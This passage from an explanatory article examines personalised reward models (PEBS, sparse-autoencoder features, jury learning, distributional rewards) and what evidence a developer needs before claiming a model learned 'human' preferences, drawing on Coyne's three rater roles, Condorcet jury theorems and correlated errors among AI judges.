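These methods all need enough choices from each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) studies 200 users of Community Alignment with a median of 225 response pairs each. Its test set from PRISM has a median of only 15 pairs per user, and the paper notes that failing to find personal differences there could reflect the small samples. In one of their two datasets, Cai and colleagues used 100 or 150 training pairs for each familiar rater and 50 for each new one.

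One way to handle small samples is to start from the average rater and move towards the individual's own data only as far as that data justifies. *PEBS* does this for the 0–100 scores in PRISM. It leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a line for each person that converts the reward into that person's score. One number, the slope, describes how much the person's score changes with the reward, and another, the offset, describes how generous the person is overall. Each number is then a blend:

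estimate for rater i = ωᵢ · (rater i's own fit) + (1 − ωᵢ) · (average fit), where ωᵢ = τ² / (τ² + Vᵢ)

Here τ² is the variance between raters, and Vᵢ is the uncertainty in rater i's own fit. Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 23 points around their own fitted line. For a rater with 6 ratings, ω = 0.53, so their own fit makes up about half of the estimate. With 60 ratings, ω rises to 0.92.

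The method was tested on 1,394 PRISM participants, using ratings held back from the fitting:

| Conversion from reward to score | Error (root mean square, in points) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| A separate line, blended with the average | 23.33 |

The blend reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone, but it didn't predict choices any better. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the personal lines, because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two responses scores higher. For the same reason, best-of-n sampling would pick the same response for everyone.

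Part of the improvement came from learning which raters give high scores in general, and this part appeared even when the rewards were shuffled so that they carried no information about the responses. *PEBS* reports that learning each rater's slope, which does require a meaningful reward, produced a smaller gain. The method increased the error on two of three Llama-family reward models trained to score coherence.

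A person who has rated nothing gets the average line, which is based only on people who took part. Learning shared functions has a similar limit, because the functions can represent only differences that appeared in the pool. For example, people who use a screen reader may find tables tiresome to listen to. If no rater used a screen reader, the model may have no function that captures this preference, and even a new user's own choices might not be enough for the model to represent it.

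### Personal weights on readable features

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) personalised a feature that people can understand and make decisions about. Their method first converts both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns 32 features from these differences. On average, about four are active for each pair.

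A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another language model then labels 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers keep the description if the labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that raters choose a response, controlling for length.

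Across seven datasets, predictions from these features had an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. They also matched 60% of the explanations that Community Alignment's raters wrote for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

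A readable description of a preference can still mislead. Community Alignment's raters were much less likely to choose responses that emphasised sustainability. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The raters were not obviously hostile to environmentalism, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could nevertheless learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

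To find out where raters differed, the researchers gave each rater a separate weight for each feature:

P(rater a chooses response A) = σ( α + β_ja · z_j + γ · (difference in length) )

Here z_j is the value of feature j for the pair, and β_ja is the weight rater a gives that feature. The weights for feature j follow a normal distribution across raters with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j, so a large τ_j means that raters differ a lot in how much weight they give the feature.

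Raters differed most in whether they preferred prose to an itemised list. The mean for this feature was −0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An ordinary reward model would learn to score lists higher for everyone, including the raters who preferred paragraphs.

The researchers then tested whether learning this one preference for each person improved predictions. They fitted a shared model using only raters with fewer than 100 annotations, roughly the less active half. For each of the more active raters, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to learn a personal adjustment to the weight on paragraphs, holding all other weights fixed. A penalty kept the adjustment close to zero unless the rater's choices clearly supported a larger one. The researchers tested each adjusted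 model on that rater's remaining conversations.

Prediction improved by up to 1.1% in AUC, with the largest gain at 16 conversations. With fewer conversations, choosing those with the clearest contrast between paragraphs and lists worked better than choosing at random. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature on which most raters lean the same way. Movva and colleagues say that less transparent methods may improve prediction more, but theirs lets a developer adapt formatting to each user without also adapting, for example, political content.

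The order of fitting is useful when a few raters supply most of the data. The shared weights were set without the busiest raters' data, so their volume could not affect what everyone else gets by default. But the test included only active raters, so it doesn't show how well the method works for someone with only three conversations.

Features also depend on how the responses differed. PRISM took responses from 21 language models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, which differed more in content. If no pair in a dataset contrasts two qualities, the dataset can't be used to learn which one people prefer, even if its pool of raters is large and varied. The 18% share was measured among Community Alignment's raters, and could be quite different among people who would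 never join such a project.

### Do models learn prolific raters best?

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found little sign that methods designed to predict individual raters do better on raters who supplied more labels. Geva and colleagues, by contrast, found that models generally recognised the writers who contributed most best, and an ordinary reward model leans towards the preferences of whoever supplied most of the data.

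They trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. For each rater, they compared the predictions with ratings held back for testing, and fitted this model to the errors:

error = (average for that algorithm on that dataset) + 0.025 · D + 0.001 · S + γ · T

D measures how often other people who rated the same texts gave a different rating from the rater's. S is the share of texts the rater left unrated, so it is low for prolific raters. T is the logarithm of the rater's number of test ratings, which the researchers included because prolific raters tend to have more test ratings. All three are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average.

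Raters who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. The estimated effect of disagreement was 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), which corresponds to an increase of 250 in the mean squared error on a 100-point scale. The effect of leaving more texts unrated was not significant (p = 0.16, confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003). Even at the top of that interval, it would be about an eighth as large as the effect of disagreement.

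This makes sense if the algorithms predict a person largely from other people's ratings. Someone with ordinary opinions is then easy to predict from a few labels, but someone with unusual opinions may still be hard to predict after hundreds. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model predicts its most active raters well or everyone else badly.

Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. They did not remove anyone's labels and measure the effect. Prolific raters might, for example, be faster and less careful, which would make them harder to predict and hide a benefit from having more of their data. The regression also gave more weight to raters with more test ratings, so its result is weaker evidence about people who supplied only a few. A direct test would train the same algorithm on 20, 100 and 500 labels from one rater and compare its accuracy for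 that person.

The result for disagreement is ambiguous, because a rater who disagrees with others and is hard to predict may be careless, or may be careful but hold a minority view. The researchers suggest that developers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably lower the error, but some of the reduction could come from teaching raters to hide real differences.

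A prolific rater can still dominate an ordinary reward model, because her influence on the shared scores is separate from how accurately a personalised model predicts her judgements. The datasets also contain ratings of single texts, so the effects may differ in size when raters choose between responses instead.

### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict how individual raters would respond, the developer can choose whose predictions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for detecting toxic comments. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with other matching raters, then takes the median of the averages.

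The system predicted individual raters' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicted the same rating for every rater. Its error in predicting the combined rating was also lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.41. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as default juries drawn from the dataset would have had. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

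*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes the same idea for language models, with personalised reward models as the potential jurors.

A jury makes the choice of raters explicit, but it can also concentrate influence in a few of them. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters includes four people from some group, and the developer reserves two of twelve seats for that group. Those four people supply a sixth of the votes in every verdict, and if one of them has unusual views about sarcasm, the verdicts will reflect it. Developers should therefore calculate the effective number of raters from the jury weights as well as the dataset. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that people who disagree with the rest of the pool are harder to predict, so errors may also be larger for these jurors. A group with no members in the dataset can't have a seat unless the developer lets the model guess how its members would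 vote.

### Predicting a range of scores

Without rater codes, a developer can still train a reward model to show where people disagree. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each response an average score μ and a spread s. It treats the score that a random rater would give as a draw from a normal distribution with that average and spread. The loss for a comparison is

loss = −log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √( s(chosen)² + s(rejected)² ) )

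where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If one response leads by a point on average and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of choices will favour it. If both spreads are 2, the prediction falls to 64%.

The model can't determine from a single pair whether people are divided or the responses are nearly equal, since a small lead with small spreads could also give 64%. The model needs comparisons with other responses. A response that beats weak alternatives only 64% of the time, but also beats strong ones fairly often, probably has a large spread. In a simulation where the researchers knew which alternatives divided people, the model gave those alternatives large spreads. On real preference data, though, the similar model that Zhang and colleagues tested was only modestly better than guessing at finding divisive pairs.

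A developer can use the spread of scores across raters to send divisive prompts to more raters, or to make the policy more cautious. For example, subtracting the spread from the average score would favour a response with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5 over one with an average of 1.2 and a spread of 2.

The spread of scores doesn't show which raters disagree. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that these models average over raters separately for each response, so they can't track one person's preferences across responses. If bulleted answers and jokes both have large spreads, the spreads don't show whether the same people like both. A policy trained on these scores could learn to put bullets and jokes in the same answer, which might suit almost nobody.

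The spread also gives more weight to raters who made more comparisons, unless the developer has the codes to reweight the data. When everyone in the pool agrees, the spread will be small even if people outside the pool would have chosen differently. A developer who takes a small spread to mean general agreement will be most confident about the questions on which a narrow pool is most misleading.

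## Deciding whose preferences the model can be said to have learned

A developer who claims that a model has learned "human" preferences needs evidence about who the raters were, what role they played, and how well the model predicts their choices.

In 2022, two leading developers were fairly careful about whose preferences they said their models had learned. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT as aligned to a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to human values in general. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model by supplying many of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI took customers from a waitlist that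 had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to test training methods, not define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret both words for themselves, though they did tell them that lying isn't helpful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open how a released model should behave, and suggests that an independent organisation could build a preference dataset and give more of society a say in it.

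Both companies also used broader language. OpenAI wrote in its abstract about aligning models with "human intent", and Anthropic referred in a heading to "Alignment with Human Values". Someone who read only those lines would think the companies were claiming much more than either defended.

Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles that raters can have: extending the designers' judgement to new cases, providing evidence about something, and holding authority as representatives of the public. A pool of forty people, about the size of InstructGPT's, may be large enough for one role but not for another.

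### Extending the designers' judgement

In the first role, raters try to answer as the designers would if they had the time. The designers can overrule any answer they disagree with, because their own view is the standard. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category.

Forty raters are enough to teach a model its designers' preferences, and so is one, if she reliably gives the answers the designers would give. Additional raters speed up the work and average out mistakes, but the developer doesn't need them to supply a variety of preferences. A rater who labels a large share of the data can still spoil much of it by misreading the instructions. The developer should measure how often raters agree with the designers on cases the designers have judged separately.

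A reward model may match the designers' judgement better than individual raters do. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices than with the crowdworkers, possibly because training averaged out some individual mistakes. However, the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

### Giving evidence about facts

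Raters can also provide evidence about something that doesn't depend on the designers' opinions, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a medicine. The usual argument for asking many people is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose n people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person is right with the same probability p, which is more than one half, and their errors are independent. If n is odd, then

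P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. This probability rises as n increases and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct votes settles close to p, which is above one half. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 is right 68% of the time and a majority of 41 is right 90% of the time.

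By that standard, about forty raters would be plenty if they all judged the same pair of responses. But most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so no other rater could outvote a wrong choice. A reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs, which should help it learn that invented quotations are bad but helps much less with the correct dose of a specific medicine.

The independence condition is also hard to meet. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share instructions, training and time pressure. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, although clicking on the links would have exposed the problem.

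Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time on four-fifths of questions. On the other fifth, the wrong response includes an impressive-looking link that doesn't work, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. Overall, each rater is right 66% of the time. The table compares these raters with raters who are right 66% of the time on every question and make independent errors.

| Raters judging each question | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared weakness for dead links |
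|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 5 | 78% | 75% |
| 41 | 98% | 80% |
| 4,001 | nearly 100% | 80% |

Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right on ordinary questions, but more likely to be wrong on questions with dead links. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences never push a voter's chance of being right below one half, the majority still approaches the truth, but more slowly. In this example, requiring raters to open the links would help more than hiring another 4,000 people with the same habit.

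A small expert pool can also be more accurate than a large one. If five specialists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority of 41 members of the public who are each right 55% of the time. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an indicator of competence such as a university degree can be misleading.

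The theorem applies only when there is a correct answer. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) assumes that voters choose between exactly two alternatives. If both responses are wrong, the majority can at best pick the less harmful one, and the reward model will learn to score that response higher. If the responses differ only in whether they use bullet points, there may be no correct choice. Anthropic's hope for the "wisdom of the crowd" therefore makes more sense for accuracy than for tone.

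Even for accuracy, the wisdom of the crowd depends on raters noticing errors. Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation that wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward model scored the second much higher. It had trained only on model-written responses, so these human-written answers were an unusually hard test. But the researchers also warned, based on their model's own mistakes, that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough.

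### Giving evidence about what people want

Ratings may instead be used as evidence of what a community prefers or finds offensive. Coyne suggests that raters can provide this evidence either by being a representative sample of the community or by being good judges of what its members think.

If the raters are a sample of a larger population, their disagreements are evidence too. Removing raters who disagree with the designers would distort the result, and so would training on majority verdicts, which hide the size of the minority. The developer should keep the share of raters who chose each response.

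A random sample of forty people can estimate an average preference fairly well, but it is much less useful for studying small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, such a sample would include two of its members on average, and about 13% of such samples would include none. OpenAI's researchers suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a response particularly affects that group, but with forty raters this could mean relying on one or two people.

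InstructGPT's labelers were not a random sample of any community, so a small standard error would not show that their average was close to the public's.

Annotators who are good at judging a community's opinions don't need to be representative of it, and a few of them might be enough. To check that they are good at this, the developer has to ask the community directly about at least a sample of the responses.

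### Holding authority as representatives

Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, whether or not their answer is correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their decisions.

He sets no minimum group size, although he thinks people would more readily accept the authority of a group than of one randomly chosen person. Courts let twelve jurors decide a verdict, so forty randomly chosen people might be enough. Four thousand raters hired through a vendor would have no authority if the developer had selected them for agreeing with its researchers and could discard their answers.

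Even a representative pool has less authority when a few raters do much of the work. If the work is divided as it was for WebGPT, five people provide about half the judgments. A legislature would need a good reason to give some members ten times as many votes as others, and working faster is not a good reason to give some raters more influence.

The raters also need to know that they are making a decision. Coyne suggests asking them whether the system should be able to produce a response, so that they know what their answer is for. InstructGPT's labelers had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear whether they should apply OpenAI's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why raters often disagree. A developer could test this by giving different wordings to random halves of a pool and comparing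 how often the raters within each half agree.

His example of raters having authority in practice is the jury system of Gordon and colleagues, in which a developer chooses the make-up of a jury and a model predicts its votes. This is a generous reading, because the developer keeps most of the authority. The raters never see most of the cases and have no say in who sits on the jury.

### Claiming a role the raters did not have

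Coyne uses "misattribution" for cases where a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match how it chose, instructed or used them. Suppose a company screens raters for agreement with its researchers, then tells the public that "people" decided which topics its model refuses to discuss. If the refusals cause harm, the company can blame the raters, although it kept control of the outcome. He calls this "responsibility laundering". A company that openly says it is extending its own judgement keeps the responsibility, which he thinks may be desirable.

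He also argues that Anthropic diluted its crowdworkers' independent judgement by discussing hard cases with them in a chat channel. This related criticism seems weaker, because *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the channel as a way to make sure the pay was fair and to let workers report problems.

A developer's best reply to the charge is that it wanted to find out what the public wants. Coyne accepts that designers can have this preference, in which case they should choose raters for their ability to track the public's views. OpenAI could make this argument because it wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Screening labelers would then be an attempt to measure those preferences rather than suppress them.

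This reply is coherent but needs evidence. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, who may not have been good judges of what other groups prefer. To support the claim, OpenAI could ask members of those groups to judge a set of responses, then check whether screened raters predict their answers better than unscreened raters do. Even if they did, that would not make them representatives. Coyne thinks raters lack authority if they are selected for agreement and overruled when they disagree.

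Developers can also reply that "human feedback" only means that people, rather than a program or another model, supplied the labels. That is a fair use of the phrase. "Human preferences" is more ambiguous, since it can mean the preferences of some humans or of humans in general.

### Do most people share these preferences?

A more direct defence of the word "human" is that most people want the same things from a model. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, it replied with more story ideas, while InstructGPT began the story. Almost anyone who asked for the story would prefer the second response, so it hardly matters which forty people the developer asks.

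Much of what the early models learned was probably of this kind. The argument is weaker for length, format, tone and refusals, which accounted for many of the disagreements among raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It may also get weaker as models improve, because when both responses are correct, raters have to choose on other grounds, which are more often matters of taste.

When Anthropic's researchers looked only at pairs in which both responses had high scores, the reward model's accuracy fell. They suggested that good responses may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contained fewer of them, and that the two scores in such pairs tend to be close. None of these explanations requires people to have different tastes, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they do.

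Some developers could make the weaker claim that people outside the pool like the model. OpenAI has some evidence for this, since labelers who supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But people can like a model without sharing the preferences it learned.

Suppose a new model is more accurate than the old one and also uses more bullet points. Everyone values the extra accuracy at 2 points on the reward model's scale. The raters value the extra bullets at 0.6 points, while people outside the pool dislike them by the same amount. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the raters choose the new model 93% of the time (σ(2.6)), and the outsiders choose it 80% of the time (σ(1.4)). The outsiders clearly prefer the new model, but between two equally accurate responses, they would choose the one with fewer bullets 65% of the time.

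To show that most people share a preference, the developer has to isolate it. To test a preference for bullet points, for example, the developer has to show people pairs of responses that differ only in format. The people should be a random sample of the population named in the claim, and the developer should report results for separate groups as well as the average. If the claim is about humans in general, the sample can't consist only of English speakers in two parts of the world.

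### When a model replaces the raters

In AI feedback, a language model compares the responses in place of human raters. One version, Constitutional AI, gives the model a list of written principles to apply. Coyne notes that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and that early studies found it did about as well or better on benchmarks.

If one model makes every comparison, the effective number of raters is one, however many comparisons it makes. That number leaves out the many people whose writing the model learned from. Coyne argues that when a model decides whether a response is "harmful", it draws on how all those people used the word. But the model combines their views in its own way, and the same bias can affect every comparison. If its developer trained it with RLHF, it may also pass on the tastes of an earlier pool of raters, whom the new dataset would not identify.

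Using several models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets about what follows from a sentence or what best explains a situation. One hundred people had labelled each item, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched the most common human answer.

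Kohli calculated each panel's effective sample size, or number of effective votes, from the average correlation between the models' errors. The table gives these figures and shows how far each panel's accuracy fell below what Kohli predicted for nine models with similar individual error rates and independent errors.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
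| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Shortfall from independent voting (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. Standard ways of combining votes, such as giving more weight to accurate models, closed at most 11% of the shortfall. In a test on comparisons between two responses, the effective number of votes was 2.0, so the problem isn't confined to questions about sentences.

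Some of the models' errors may have been reasonable answers, because a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. The models were also older than today's best, and Kohli studied panels used for evaluation rather than training. People's errors overlapped too, though less than the models' did. The paper's figures for effective human votes are 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three datasets.

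Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66. A developer who kept only the labels that every model agreed on would keep these errors and couldn't detect them from the verdicts.

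Written principles have one clear advantage over a small pool of raters. If the developer publishes them, anyone can read them and object, whereas the standards that forty raters had in mind may never be written down. However, the people who wrote the principles may be an even smaller group than the raters. A principle as broad as "avoid harm" also leaves most of the decision to the judging model, while a detailed rule about medical advice leaves much less. In most cases, the accurate claim is that the model follows principles the company chose, as another model interpreted them.

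In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, but it may not have approved how the model applies them. The developer could ask the group's members to judge a random sample of response pairs and compare their choices with the model's. In another variation, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model infers principles from people's comparisons. This could make an annotator pool's preferences easier to inspect, but the principles would still reflect only that pool.

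### Matching the claim to the evidence

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge, so that a developer can use different people for each. He would let the company decide its model's style, but would consult the community about what is offensive and people with relevant knowledge about facts. He would give representatives of the public the authority to decide how a model handles political controversies, such as whether it should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and he points out that this raises the same choice between the three roles.

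The table lists the evidence a developer would need for some common claims. A developer making any of these claims should also report the number of raters, the top-5 share and the effective number of raters, or name the model that replaced the raters.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The reward model predicts our raters' preferences." | Accuracy on those raters' unused comparisons, alongside how often they agree with one another |
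| "The model follows our company's judgement." | The instructions to raters, and agreement between the designers and both the raters and the reward model |
| "The model follows our written principles." | The principles, who chose them, and a sample of the judging model's verdicts checked by people |
| "People outside the pool prefer this model." | Choices by new people who haven't seen the raters' instructions, with the competing model named |
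| "The model gives accurate answers." | Checks by qualified people against reliable sources, including questions on which raters tend to make the same mistake |
| "The model reflects what people in this country want." | A random sample of that country's people, pairs that isolate each preference, and results for minority groups |
| "The public decided how the model behaves." | Random or representative selection, equal votes, a prior commitment to accept the result, and a record of any decisions the company overruled |
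| "The model has learned human preferences." | Evidence that most people share each preference, across countries and languages; without it, the name of the group that supplied the data |
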